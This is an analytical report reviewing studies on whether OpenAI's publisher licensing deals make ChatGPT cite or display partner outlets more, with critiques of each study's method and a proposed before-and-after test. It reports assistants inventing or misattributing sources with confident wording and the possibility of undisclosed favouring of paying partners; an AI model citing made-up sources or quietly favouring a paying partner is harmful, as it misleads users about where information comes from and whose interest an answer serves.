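Instructions worked much better when they gave the model a goal. In a shopping test by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. A developer could therefore probably get a model to favour partners by adding a line to its standing instructions. Removing a preference the model has already learned looks harder.

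Content deals probably didn't cause the preferences in these experiments. Models with strong preferences mostly ranked outlets in a similar order, even though they came from American, French and Chinese developers that don't share OpenAI's contracts. Khan and colleagues suggest the similarity comes from the large amount of web text all these models learn from. They did not establish the cause, and the models they tested are small and now fairly old.

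The effect also depends on the task. When Chen and Koudas asked models to rank five products, each with an excerpt from an outside source, revealing the publishers' names made little difference. With ChatGPT's model, it changed the rankings 1.3 times as much as repeating the prompt did, and with Gemini's, 1.6 times as much. The publisher was a minor detail in that task, whereas Khan and colleagues had asked the models to judge journalism. Most questions about news probably fall between these two tasks.

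Familiar websites had an advantage in ChatGPT's actual searches. Chen and Koudas asked its model, without search, which websites it would recommend for each question. When ChatGPT searched, those websites ranked higher, and at equal rank their odds of being cited were 1.6 times as high as other websites'. If another page had a 12.2% chance of being cited, this would correspond to a chance of about 18%. The association doesn't show that familiarity caused the advantage, since well-known websites may also have better pages.

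### Whether training on a partner's archive could create a preference

A training licence could make a model more familiar with a partner without anyone deciding to favour it. Suppose OpenAI trains a model on 30 years of the *Ledger*'s articles. The paper's name would appear in the training data beside thousands of careful reports, some about Eastmoor. When a resident later asks about the bridge, the model might add "National Ledger" to its search query, choose the paper from the results, or link to the paper's home page from memory.

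This would be partner preference, but an auditor who read OpenAI's ranking code and the model's instructions would find no rule that favours partners.

Some evidence supports parts of this chain. Chen and Koudas report that ChatGPT wrote a brand into its search queries in 67% of cases when its model had recommended that brand without searching, and in 11% of cases otherwise. These brands were mostly internet providers, though, and the pattern may differ for newspapers.

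The two studies disagree about how often ChatGPT cites pages from memory, probably because RESONEO recorded the consumer product while Chen and Koudas used the API. All 22,315 cited addresses that Chen and Koudas checked were among the search results. In RESONEO's data, 85% of citations in "instant" mode, in which the model answers without extended reasoning, pointed to addresses that no search had returned. Some of these addresses came from maps and product cards, and many of the rest looked like home pages the model had remembered. Memory may therefore matter more for ordinary users than the API results suggest.

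Nobody seems to have publicly tested whether training on a licensed archive makes a model favour the publisher. Chen and Koudas offer a related hypothesis, which they say needs experiments, that changing what a model has learned about a brand could make the brand more visible. Khan and colleagues searched ten collections of training text for outlets' names together with the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't explain how the models ranked outlets: Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often but ranked high. But these counts measure how people write about an outlet, and a licensed archive would add the outlet's own articles.

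Later training can change a model's preferences. Khan and colleagues compared two models built on the same version of Meta's Llama, one finished by Meta and the other by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found markedly different preferences. Training on a licensed archive might have a similar effect, though probably a small one for a famous newspaper, which already appears in the open-web text used to train models. The *Courier* might gain more from a training licence than the *Ledger*, but is much less likely to be offered one.

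Researchers could test this by training two copies of an open model, one with the archive and one without, and then repeating the experiment with swapped names. A developer could do the same with its own models.

### Feature boxes and TollBit's clickthrough figures

Even after ChatGPT has chosen its sources, a deal could affect how visible each one is. The median answer in RESONEO's data listed about 20 pages at the bottom of the Sources panel, placed five at the top and cited three in the text. When several sources support one citation, the link shows only the first one's name, followed by something like "+1". ChatGPT's standing instructions are to order these sources by how well they support the point. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT search* shows publishers' logos on the Sources button, so OpenAI also has to decide whose logos appear there.

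Partners seem to get more prominent display as well as a logo. Buttle (2025), in *Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate*, describes large feature boxes that ChatGPT displays for certain relevant prompts, and says that OpenAI's deals provide this prominence. This would fit the "priority placement" in the leaked deck, at least in the weaker sense of a better position for articles that ChatGPT had already chosen.

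A feature box alone doesn't change which sources ChatGPT uses. The choice of sources would change if OpenAI had promised to show a certain number of boxes, because ChatGPT would then need partners' articles to fill them. There is no public evidence of such a promise.

The clickthrough figure in Buttle's headline comes from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access. In the second quarter of 2025, publishers with OpenAI deals had a clickthrough rate from ChatGPT almost seven times that of publishers without them. TollBit (2025) speculates that AI companies may be putting partners' names and logos at the front of their citation lists.

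The gap later narrowed as clickthrough rates fell for both groups. For sites with deals, the rate dropped from 8.8% in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.33% in the fourth, according to Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren't slowing web scraping*. For publishers without deals, it dropped from 0.8% in the second quarter to 0.27% in the fourth (TollBit, 2026), leaving the partners' rate about five times as high. TollBit attributed the early part of the partners' decline to more of them sharing the prominent positions. That can't explain why the rate for publishers without deals fell by about two-thirds, so much of the later decline probably had a cause common to both groups.

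Partners might get more clicks even if ChatGPT displayed every source identically, because most are famous newspapers and people may prefer to click on a name they know. Subject matter also affects clicks. TollBit found that business and entertainment articles get more visits per scrape than articles about consumer technology or lifestyle. TollBit compared different publishers, but comparing the same publishers before and after they signed deals would be much more informative.

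Another problem is that TollBit appears to calculate its rate of less than 1% by dividing visits by scrapes. It says that AI applications scrape pages 135 times for every visitor they send, which gives a rate of about 0.7%. But the number of scrapes can be very different from the number of people who saw a link. TollBit's own tests showed, for example, that ChatGPT keeps a copy of a page for about 30 minutes and reuses it for other users.

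Suppose one in 100 people who see a link click on it, whichever newspaper it leads to. Within half an hour, 50 people ask about a story in the *Ledger*, and ChatGPT scrapes the page once. The paper gets an average of half a visit per scrape, a rate of 50%. One person asks about a story in the *Courier*, which ChatGPT also scrapes once, so that paper gets a hundredth of a visit per scrape, a rate of 1%. The *Ledger*'s rate is 50 times as high only because more people asked about its story. Articles that partners send directly to OpenAI could inflate the partners' rates further, since ChatGPT may not need to scrape those articles at all.

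TollBit's scraping data come closer to measuring which sources ChatGPT selects. In the second quarter of 2025, ChatGPT scraped partners' sites 88% more per page than other publishers' sites, up from 10% more in the first quarter. This suggests that ChatGPT consulted partners more often, but the popularity of partners' sites or blocking by publishers without deals could explain part of the difference.

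OpenAI now has better figures than TollBit's and has begun to share some of them. Since November 2026, its Business Hub has shown verified businesses how often ChatGPT mentions them and how many clicks they get. *Businesses gain ChatGPT click and mention counts in OpenAI's Business Hub* (Rijo, 2026) gives an example in which 690 mentions led to 24 clicks in 28 days, or about 3.5%. If partners and similar publishers without deals pooled these numbers, they could compare clicks per mention, which would be a fairer test of prominence. They still couldn't tell whether a deal had increased the number of mentions, because the tool doesn't show users' prompts or rivals' rankings (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT builds mention and click charts for verified businesses*).

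The table lists what a deal could change at each step, the main evidence and what remains hidden.

| Step | What a deal could change | Evidence | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Partners' articles arrive sooner or in greater numbers | Salomon describes a direct channel for partners; small sites without deals are also in the index | Which of a publisher's pages the index holds |
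| Ranking | Partners get a bonus | Nobody has tested for a bonus; Chen and Koudas found that order alone can change ChatGPT's citations by 17.6 points | The ranking signals and, since July 2026, which system supplied each result |
| Use of the text | ChatGPT may paraphrase less of a partner's article | RESONEO found a 100-word limit only on known licensees' sites | The contract terms behind the limits |
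| The model's choice | Instructions or training make the model favour partners | Khan and colleagues found strong preferences for some outlets, probably unrelated to deals | Which archives the model learned from, and what difference they made |
| Display | Partners get feature boxes or a better position | Buttle describes the boxes; TollBit found higher clickthrough, which has several possible causes | How often the boxes appear, and what triggers them |

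## Measurements of whether partners are cited more

Outsiders can't inspect ChatGPT's ranking signals, but they can count how often it cites each publisher. In most of these counts, ChatGPT cites OpenAI's partners more than other publishers. To show that a deal is the reason, researchers also need to estimate how often ChatGPT would cite the same partner without one. So far they have used the API, rival assistants and publishers that never signed a deal as comparisons.

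### Axel Springer in ChatGPT's German answers

Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, tested whether ChatGPT systematically favours publishers with licensing agreements. Over five weeks, they collected more than 24,000 answers to news questions for German-speaking countries from both the web interface and the API. According to The Decoder, Axel Springer's welt.de and bild.de made up about 13% of all references in the web interface and 2% in the API. Welt was the most cited source in the web interface but ranked 61st in the API, while Bild ranked fifth in the web interface and 158th in the API.

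This comparison would be close to ideal if the two versions differed only in whether the deal applied. Some evidence suggests that the deal applies mainly to the web interface. OpenAI announced that ChatGPT users would get Axel Springer's summaries, and RESONEO found Reuters in ChatGPT's answers but not in its searches through the API.

But the versions also differ in ways unrelated to Axel Springer. Almost 15% of the API's citations were to encyclopedic sources such as Wikipedia, and it often cited specialised sites such as Deutsche Handwerks Zeitung, a trade paper for skilled crafts. The web interface mostly cited journalism. Its sources overlapped by 45.5% with the top German media in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, compared with 27.3% for the API. The web interface may cite Axel Springer more simply because it favours well-known news outlets, two of which Axel Springer owns.

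Germany's public broadcasters are a useful comparison because they have no known deal with OpenAI. Their share of references was also higher in the web interface than in the API, at 34.6% compared with 12.2%. That is 2.8 times as high, while Axel Springer's share was about 6.5 times as high. If the two Springer titles had risen only as much as the broadcasters, they would have had just under 6% of the web interface's references, which leaves about 7 percentage points of their actual share unexplained.

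Those 7 points do not measure the deal's effect. The API figure is so small that rounding noticeably changes the factor. A true share of 1.5% would make it 8.7, and 2.5% would make it 5.2. Broadcasters may also be the wrong comparison for a tabloid and a conservative daily. Large private newspapers without a deal would be a better one, and if their share also rose sixfold, no increase would remain to attribute to the contract. Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues report in their abstract more outlets with licensing agreements in the web interface, but no clear or consistent pattern in the use of traditional journalism.

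A Swiss audit gives the rival explanation some support. fög, a media research centre at the University of Zurich, found that ChatGPT and Perplexity usually cite high-quality journalism, such as public broadcasters and subscription newspapers. Perplexity has no reason to honour OpenAI's contracts, so an assistant can favour established news brands without a deal.

Despite the prominence of the conservative Bild and Welt, ChatGPT's German sources averaged between 3.89 and 3.98 on a seven-point political scale, close to the population's average. When users asked for a wider selection, the web interface listed 1.9 times as many sites, but the additions included news-pravda.com, which reportedly has ties to the Russian government, and a few sites that don't exist.

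### Large gaps between the web interface and the API

A more recent audit, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), shows how far the web and API versions of an assistant can diverge on questions that have little to do with news. It used 117 product questions written by real users, such as which phone to buy. The researchers put each question three times to the logged-out web interfaces of ChatGPT and Gemini, and sent the identical question to the matching API within a third of a second of capturing each answer.

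On average, ChatGPT's web interface and API had only 12.0% of their combined websites in common, and in 60.9% of pairs they shared none. The overlap for Gemini was 14.8%. Randomness explains only part of this, since repeated runs of the same question in ChatGPT's web interface had 26.0% of websites in common, more than twice the overlap with the API. A big difference between the web interface and the API is therefore normal, and the German gap is less remarkable than it first looks.

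ChatGPT's web interface showed technology publishers such as TechRadar and Tom's Guide more often than the API did, and manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus less often. TechRadar and Tom's Guide belong to Future, which signed a deal with OpenAI in December 2024. They were the two most frequent sites in ChatGPT's web interface, each appearing in more than a tenth of the answers that displayed sources. The most frequent site in Gemini's web interface was PCMag, whose owner, Ziff Davis, is suing OpenAI.

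This could mean that contracts and lawsuits influence which reviewers ChatGPT relies on. Another possible explanation is that the web interface favors reviews over manufacturers' own pages, and that ChatGPT avoids PCMag or can't read it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make no causal claim, because the two versions may use different models and settings, and the logged-out web interface doesn't show which model it uses.

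The audit raises a problem for other research on AI citations, much of which uses APIs because they are cheap and easy to control. If partner content appears mainly in the consumer product, those studies will miss it. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, describes a second paper with a similar result, in which the API's citations matched ChatGPT's more often by site than by exact page.

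### OtterlyAI and PressRanger's 48% premium

The largest study of deals and citations comes from two vendors, OtterlyAI and PressRanger. OtterlyAI sells software that monitors how often AI assistants mention a brand, and PressRanger sells a public relations platform, so both benefit when companies worry about their visibility in AI answers. In August 2026, they combined 129.3 million citations from seven AI search products, recorded in June, with their list of deals covering 314 publisher websites.

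On ChatGPT, cited pages from OpenAI's partners averaged 10.2 citations each, 48% more than the 6.9 for publishers without any deal. On Google's AI Overviews, Google's partners were cited slightly less than similar publishers without deals. On Perplexity, its partners were cited about as much as other publishers.

A higher citation rate among partners is weak evidence that their deals caused it. On Microsoft's Copilot, publishers that had signed with OpenAI, Amazon, Meta or Perplexity had 61 to 85% more citations per cited page than publishers without deals, depending on the developer. Microsoft had its own agreements with only some of these publishers. OtterlyAI and PressRanger conclude that Copilot favours large publishers. ChatGPT could favour them too.

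A better measure is how much larger a partner's premium is on its own developer's platform than elsewhere. Pages from publishers that had signed only with OpenAI had 2.12 times as many citations as other publishers' pages on ChatGPT (a premium of 112%) and 1.45 times as many on the other platforms (a premium of 45%). Dividing 2.12 by 1.45 gives about 1.46, so if the 45% captures the general advantage of being a large or well-made site, a further 46% is specific to ChatGPT. Publishers that had signed only with Google had no larger premium on Google's platform than elsewhere, and those that had signed only with Perplexity had a very slightly larger one on Perplexity.

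The 112% premium for publishers that signed only with OpenAI is probably the most suggestive number in the study, but it doesn't fit well with the rest. OpenAI's partners as a whole have a premium of 48%, so those that also signed with other developers must be below 48%. If OpenAI's contract caused the premium, it is hard to see why an additional contract with Amazon or Meta would shrink it. OpenAI might give better terms to publishers that deal only with OpenAI, though there is no public evidence of that. It seems more likely that the OpenAI-only publishers happen to produce the kind of page that ChatGPT cites a lot.

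The home advantage also disappears when all of OpenAI's partners are included. Across the seven platforms, partners averaged 10.7 citations per cited page and got 57.9% of their citations from ChatGPT. Of every 1,000 citations, 579 were on ChatGPT, spread over about 57 pages, and the other 421 were spread over about 37 pages, an average of 11.5 per page. Publishers without deals averaged 7.3 overall and got 32.4% of their citations from ChatGPT, so the same calculation gives them an average of 7.5 outside ChatGPT. OpenAI's partners therefore averaged roughly 53% more citations per page than these publishers outside ChatGPT, slightly above the 48% difference on ChatGPT. The inputs are rounded, but more exact figures would not show a clear home advantage.

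### Why citations per cited page can mislead

All these averages leave out pages that an assistant never cited. Suppose ChatGPT cites 100 of the *National Ledger*'s pages ten times each without a deal. With a deal, it also cites 100 of the paper's minor stories once each. The deal has helped the *Ledger*, which now has 1,100 citations instead of 1,000, but its average per cited page has fallen from 10 to 5.5. The average can also rise without any extra citations, if the same 1,000 go to 50 pages instead of 100.

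OtterlyAI and PressRanger tried to make the comparison fairer by matching each partner with publishers that had a similar number of citations. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds* that they haven't explained how they chose the matches. If they matched on ChatGPT citations, the check is nearly meaningless, because two publishers with 1,000 citations each can differ in average citations per cited page only if they have different numbers of cited pages.

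Total citations avoid this problem, and the study's totals seem to give more support to the idea of partner preference. OpenAI's partners had 579 citations on ChatGPT for every 421 on the other platforms, a ratio of 1.38. Publishers without deals had 324 for every 676, a ratio of 0.48. The partners' ratio was therefore about 2.9 times as high. ChatGPT cited far more of their pages, which the average number of citations per page doesn't measure.

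A factor of 2.9 is large, but much of it could come from access and geography. Many publishers without a deal block OpenAI's search crawler, which lowers their ChatGPT citations but may not affect their citations on other platforms. English-language sites also received 88.7% of the citations that went to licensed publishers, and in the German-speaking countries Perplexity, not ChatGPT, cited licensed publishers most. If the publishers without deals include more German sites, they will appear to do badly on ChatGPT even if it treats all publishers alike.

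The study also provides little evidence about news in the usual sense, because dated news articles made up 5.1% of citations to licensed publishers. Best-of lists made up 38.1%, buying guides and money advice 15.1%, and product reviews 5.6%, or 58.8% in total. (Abu-Fadel gives a total of 46.9% for what appear to be the same three categories.) The most cited pages included software reviews on TechRadar and insurance guides on Forbes Advisor.

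One reason may be the choice of questions. OtterlyAI's customers are marketers, who presumably track questions about products more than other topics. Assistants can also cite a list of the best laptops in answers to thousands of slightly different questions for months, while a story about a council vote is relevant to a few questions for a week. A publisher with many product lists will have a high average even without a contract.

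Publishers without deals are cited often in the same data. NerdWallet, Healthline, Bankrate and the German sites Finanztip and Handelsblatt each had more citations than every licensed publisher except Forbes and TechRadar. In a separate sample of 16 US industries, specialist and trade publications received 75.8% of the citations to news and media sites. Licensed publishers had 17.2% of the citations to specialist and trade publications, compared with 54.7% of those to mainstream outlets.

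### The Guardian on ChatGPT and Gemini

Another possible comparison is between rival assistants. In January 2026, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, published an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the Guardian, an OpenAI partner since February 2025, was a source in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. The Telegraph appeared in 4%, The Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none.

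IPPR had Anthropic's Claude write 100 news questions and collected more than 2,500 links in October and November 2025. It counted only links in the text of an answer, and each link only once, according to *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026).

ChatGPT's heavy use of the Guardian may not be a result of the deal, because the Guardian was also Gemini's top source, appearing in 53% of its answers. The Guardian also made up a larger share of Gemini's citations to publishers (37%) than of ChatGPT's (27%). The share of answers in which the Guardian appeared differed by 5 percentage points between the two assistants, which could easily be due to chance with 100 questions. But chance could also be hiding a real effect of 10 points or more, so the audit can't rule out partner preference.

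Gemini is a useful comparison only if Google wasn't paying the Guardian for the same thing. Google did have a paid deal with the Guardian, which joined the British version of Google News Showcase in July 2022. *Guardian takes Google cash and signs up to News Showcase* (Ponsford, 2022) estimated the deal at more than £5 million a year. But Showcase pays for content on Google News, and Press Gazette reported that every national newspaper publisher in Britain had joined before the end of 2022. Showcase money therefore can't explain why Gemini cited the Guardian so much more than the Telegraph or the Mail.

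Google's newer AI scheme is harder to dismiss, because Google and the Guardian were probably already negotiating it while IPPR was running its questions. Google announced the scheme, a paid pilot with publishers including the Guardian, on 10 December 2025, just after IPPR had finished collecting answers. But nothing public suggests that they discussed Gemini's answers. *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* (Stein and Zaidi, 2025) describes the pilot as a test of AI article overviews and audio briefings in Google News. It lists separate partners that supply real-time information to Gemini, and the Guardian isn't among them.

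The Guardian would probably have been prominent on ChatGPT even without its deal. It is a large English-language newspaper, most of its articles have no paywall, and some of its rivals are harder for assistants to read. The BBC, which blocks AI crawlers, was absent from ChatGPT and Gemini, while Google's AI Overviews used it in 52.5% of answers.

The Sun belongs to News Corp, whose deal with OpenAI covers it by name, but it appeared in only one answer out of 100, which is a further reason for doubt. If OpenAI gives all its partners' content a boost, the boost is too small to make ChatGPT use a tabloid it would otherwise leave out, at least for IPPR's questions.

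IPPR's press release goes further than its evidence when it says that AI tools "pay for and prioritise some outlets". The report is more careful and calls for answers about how financial relationships shape AI responses. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* quotes OpenAI's response that ChatGPT "draws from a broad range of publicly available sources relevant to the question". The company said it respects the choice of publishers such as BBC News that don't want ChatGPT to use their content, and pointed to its partnerships with leading British publishers. In the quoted remarks, it did not address whether those partnerships affect which sources ChatGPT selects.

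### Partner shares and the missing base rate

Some studies report only what share of ChatGPT's citations goes to partners. The earliest test was on 1 November 2024, the day after ChatGPT search launched. A journalist at Poynter (2024) searched for Florida and national news and looked at the first 100 links. Only 32 came from sources without an OpenAI deal. ChatGPT sent him to the New York Post, The Sun and People for news about Florida cities. It responded that it couldn't quote the South Florida Sun Sentinel, whose owner was suing OpenAI, because of legal proceedings. The same year, according to Abu-Fadel, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that ChatGPT misattributed and invented sources, including for publishers with deals. OpenAI has changed the product many times since these tests.

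BuzzStream, which sells software for digital public relations, published a newer and much larger count, *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* It covers about 4 million citations from ChatGPT and three Google products. OpenAI's partners received 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations. The Associated Press (AP), which BuzzStream counts as Google's only confirmed content partner, received 0.77% of the news citations in Google's products.

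Neither number can show favouritism without a base rate, which is the share of citations those publishers would get from an assistant with no deal. OpenAI had 17 partners on BuzzStream's list and Google had one, so OpenAI's partners would have a larger share even if the deals had no effect on either company's assistant. Seven of the ten most cited news sites in the whole study also belonged to OpenAI's partners.

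The natural base rate for ChatGPT's 28.5% would be the share of Google's AI citations that goes to OpenAI's partners. If that share were also 28.5%, ChatGPT would be citing those publishers at the same rate as a company with no contract with them. If it were 15%, the deals would be one possible explanation for the 13.5-point gap. BuzzStream evidently has the data for this comparison but doesn't report it.

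BuzzStream concludes that deals have little influence, partly because it understands them to be mostly about training, while citations come from live searches. That argument is weak, since many of OpenAI's contracts cover display in ChatGPT. BuzzStream's Gemini results support its conclusion better, because the AP never appeared in them even though Google had announced a real-time AP feed for Gemini. Either the feed was rarely relevant to the questions, or Gemini used it without citing the AP.

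Citation counts also vary widely among partners. *Así cita ChatGPT a los medios con acuerdo con OpenAI* (Blanco, 2026) reports figures from the search marketing company Ahrefs, which counted links in 5.5 million US answers from ChatGPT. Vogue had 42,108 citations, Car and Driver 41,603, The Wall Street Journal 18,890, Vox.com 325 and Politico 10. The owners of all five have deals with OpenAI. A contract therefore doesn't guarantee many citations, though Politico's count is so low that a technical barrier may be responsible.

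Publishers can be cited without a contract. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on 140 Canadian articles through their APIs. No Canadian news organisation had a licensing deal comparable to those in the United States and Britain, and the major ones were suing OpenAI. Still, 52% of the answers linked to at least one Canadian news site. Because the questions were about Canadian stories, the assistants had limited scope to cite foreign partners instead.

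### Other reasons why partners might be cited more

Size and quality are the most obvious other explanations for partners being cited more, and both are hard to rule out because OpenAI chose its partners partly for them. Researchers can compare a partner with other publishers of the same size, but two papers with equal audiences may still differ in how many subjects they cover or how quickly they publish. An independent rating of factual reporting helps a little, but it doesn't measure whether a newspaper has a good guide to mortgages, which may affect citations more than its political coverage does.

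A page's language affects how often it can be cited. If three-quarters of the questions in a sample are in English, an English article on electric cars could be cited in far more answers than an equally good one in Portuguese. Ahrefs's sample contains only English answers from the United States, so it probably understates how often partners such as Le Monde and the Spanish group PRISA are cited.

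Blocking makes citations before and after a deal hard to compare, because AI crawlers' access to a publisher's site often changes when the publisher signs. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that publishers including Dotdash Meredith and Condé Nast removed restrictions on AI crawlers around the time of their deals. Citations could therefore jump after signing because the block was lifted, without any change in ranking, and that would call for a different remedy than a change in ranking would.

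The same study reported that several smaller publishers had lifted their blocks without announcing anything, and suggested that some might have private deals. If so, they are wrongly counted among the publishers without deals in every comparison here, which would make the two groups look more alike and hide part of any real effect.

Publishers also try to get cited, and large ones can pay specialists to adapt their pages to AI search. *CITECHOICE* (2026) found in a controlled experiment that presenting a document in a structured format instead of plain prose raised its citations from an average of 2.69 to 3.12 per answer. The total number of citations did not reliably change, so the researchers interpret the effect as a shift of credit between sources. The benefit may be smaller outside the laboratory. Chen and Koudas found that pages whose titles and paragraphs matched users' questions did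 better, but that most of the commonly recommended practices made no difference among pages of the same website. They advise researchers to compare pages within the same website, since otherwise the effects of a page's format get mixed up with those of the publisher.

Assistants also differ in how many links they give and which outlets they cite. In the BBC test by Suzgun and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash gave an average of 4.0 links per answer and GPT-4o mini gave 1.3. An assistant that gives three times as many links will cite almost every newspaper more often. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that models from the same developer cite very similar sets of news outlets. If OpenAI's models tend to cite certain newspapers, and some of those newspapers happen to be partners, a comparison with Gemini or Perplexity will show a difference that looks like the effect of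 a deal.

### A test that could settle the question

Researchers can deal with most of these problems by comparing how often the same publisher is cited before and after it signs. Its size, quality and language will hardly change in a few months. But OpenAI may change ChatGPT during that time, so researchers also need to compare it with a similar publisher that doesn't sign. The publisher that signs may also happen to publish a run of big stories. A rival assistant would pick those up too, so researchers need to check whether that assistant also cites the publisher more.

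Suppose there are two national papers, both invented for this example. The *National Ledger* signs a content deal with OpenAI in June, and the *Daily Beacon* has no deal. Researchers ask ChatGPT and a rival assistant the same news questions in May and again in July, and count how many answers out of 100 cite each paper.

| Assistant and newspaper | May | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, *Ledger* | 22 | 36 | +14 |
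| ChatGPT, *Beacon* | 20 | 25 | +5 |
| Rival assistant, *Ledger* | 18 | 22 | +4 |
| Rival assistant, *Beacon* | 17 | 19 | +2 |

On ChatGPT, the *Ledger* gained 14 points, 9 more than the *Beacon*. On the rival assistant, which has no deal with either paper, the *Ledger* gained 2 points more than the *Beacon*, perhaps because it had a good summer. The estimated effect of the deal is therefore 9 minus 2, or 7 points, which is half the *Ledger*'s total gain on ChatGPT.

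The method assumes that the deal doesn't affect the *Beacon*. This is doubtful because an answer has room for only a few citations, and the *Ledger* may take some that would have gone to the *Beacon*. If the *Beacon* gained 5 points but would have gained 8 without the deal, the true effect on the *Ledger* is 4 points. Researchers could reduce this error by comparing the *Ledger* with several papers, including some that rarely compete with it for citations because they cover other subjects or regions.

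Researchers would need to record each site's robots.txt file throughout the study to separate the effects of ranking from those of access. Publishers that never blocked OpenAI's search crawler are the clearest cases. For the others, citations might jump on the day the publisher lifts its block, or only later, when a direct feed begins. The deal may be announced on a different date from either.

The test also needs many more questions than IPPR asked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 22 to 27 answers in 100, researchers would need about 1,150 independent answers before the deal and the same number after, and the additional comparisons would raise that number several-fold. Repeated answers to one question don't count as independent. Measuring on a single day is also unreliable. Ahrefs tracked more than 1,300 questions daily for four weeks and found that only about a quarter of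 the pages ChatGPT cited for a question appeared again the next day. Collecting enough answers is a lot of work, but Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues collected 24,000 in five weeks.

Nobody seems to have published such a test for a content deal. Zhou and colleagues used a simpler version of the method to study what happened when publishers blocked Perplexity, and someone could do the same using the dates when deals were signed.

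Several recent deals could be used to test whether publishers are cited more after signing. According to Foundation, OpenAI signed Grupo Folha and Grupo UOL in Brazil in May 2026, and the Indian publishers Bennett, Coleman & Co. and Indian Express Group in September. Folha is a poor first choice because its deal also ended a lawsuit. If ChatGPT had been avoiding the paper for legal reasons, as it did with the Sun Sentinel in 2024, Folha's citations would recover after the settlement even if OpenAI had not promised it prominence. Gemini is also a less reliable comparison for Folha, because Google had named the paper as a member of its AI pilot.

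The Indian Express looks like the better choice because Google's announcement of the pilot doesn't name it, but does name The Times of India, which Bennett, Coleman publishes. OtterlyAI and PressRanger noticed a change in ChatGPT's citation behaviour on 8 August 2026, so only answers from the following weeks would make a fair baseline. Companies that monitor AI answers continuously, such as Ahrefs and OtterlyAI, may already have data from those weeks.

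When a deal expires, researchers could run the same test in reverse, and a fall in citations would suggest that the deal had an effect. The test would be especially informative if the publisher kept its site open to OpenAI's crawlers, because access would barely change.

OpenAI could find out much faster by running a large set of real questions twice on the same day, once with its normal system and once with partners' feeds and any partner-specific rules switched off, and comparing the citations. This would measure any effect of feeds, ranking and instructions, but not a preference the model had already learned from a licensed archive.

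## When favouring a partner harms the user

If OpenAI ran that test and found that its deals increase partners' citations, it would still have to compare the answers to learn whether users had lost anything. Whether users lose depends on how good the partner's page is relative to the pages it replaces, and on whether the partner gains from what the answer recommends.

### Four cases

Suppose Eastmoor's water company finds bacteria in the supply and tells some residents to boil their tap water. When residents ask an assistant about this, it relies on the *National Ledger* because of a content deal.

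The *Ledger*'s page may be the best one available. If its reporters have published the laboratory results behind the paywall, the deal improves the answer by letting the assistant tell residents which bacteria the company found.

The *Ledger*'s page may be no better than other pages. If the *Ledger* and the *Eastmoor Courier* both reprint the company's notice, residents get the same advice whichever paper the assistant cites. The same news often seems to be available from several sources. Bridgman and Owen's audit of Canadian journalism found that AI models covered paywalled stories nearly as often as free ones (64% and 70%), mostly because they could find a free version elsewhere.

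The *Courier* still loses a citation. If it broke the story and the *Ledger* only summarised it, the assistant credits the paper that did less work. Few readers will correct this by visiting the *Courier*, because the answer often makes a visit unnecessary. Bridgman and Owen judged that ChatGPT's answers covered enough of the original reporting to reduce the need for a visit in 54% of cases, and Gemini's in 81%. If the *Courier* eventually closes, residents will get worse answers about Eastmoor, but grading today's answers would not reveal that harm.

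The *Ledger*'s page may be worse. Perhaps it says that "parts of Eastmoor" must boil their water, while the *Courier* has an updated list of streets. A resident whose street the company added this morning could then drink contaminated water. Reputable pages can cause errors of this kind. Suzgun and colleagues classified 1,497 wrong answers to their BBC news questions and found that in 32.7% the model had used a relevant page with different details. In one example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but the models used English-language maritime reports that said 10 to 12%. The researchers didn't link any of these errors to content deals.

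Finally, the *Ledger* may have a stake in the answer. For example, a resident may ask which water filter to buy when the paper earns a commission on the filters in its buying guide. The guide may still be good, so relying on it isn't necessarily harmful skew. But the commission gives the resident a reason to doubt the advice, and she may not know about it.

The deal conflicts with the user's interest only when the partner's page is worse than the alternatives or the partner has a stake in the answer. Counting citations can't distinguish these cases from those without a conflict.

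### Whether deals lead to accurate citations

Early tests showed that assistants often failed to identify even partners' articles correctly. For the Tow Center's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), researchers at Columbia University asked ChatGPT to identify the sources of 200 quotations from 20 publishers. It got 153 partly or entirely wrong and signalled doubt in only seven answers. It often cited the New York Post and The Atlantic inaccurately, although both had deals with OpenAI and allowed all its crawlers. OpenAI called the study "an atypical test of our product".

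The researchers extended the test to eight AI search tools in February 2025, and the Tow Center published the results in March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts that returned the original article in Google's first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones but also more wrong answers, because they declined less often.

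Deals did not guarantee accuracy. Time, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified best. Hearst, which owns the San Francisco Chronicle, is also an OpenAI partner, but ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the newspaper and gave no web address for that one. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies of three of ten articles from the Texas Tribune, a Perplexity partner. Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, told the researchers that the AI companies intended to present partners' content accurately but had not promised to be right every time.

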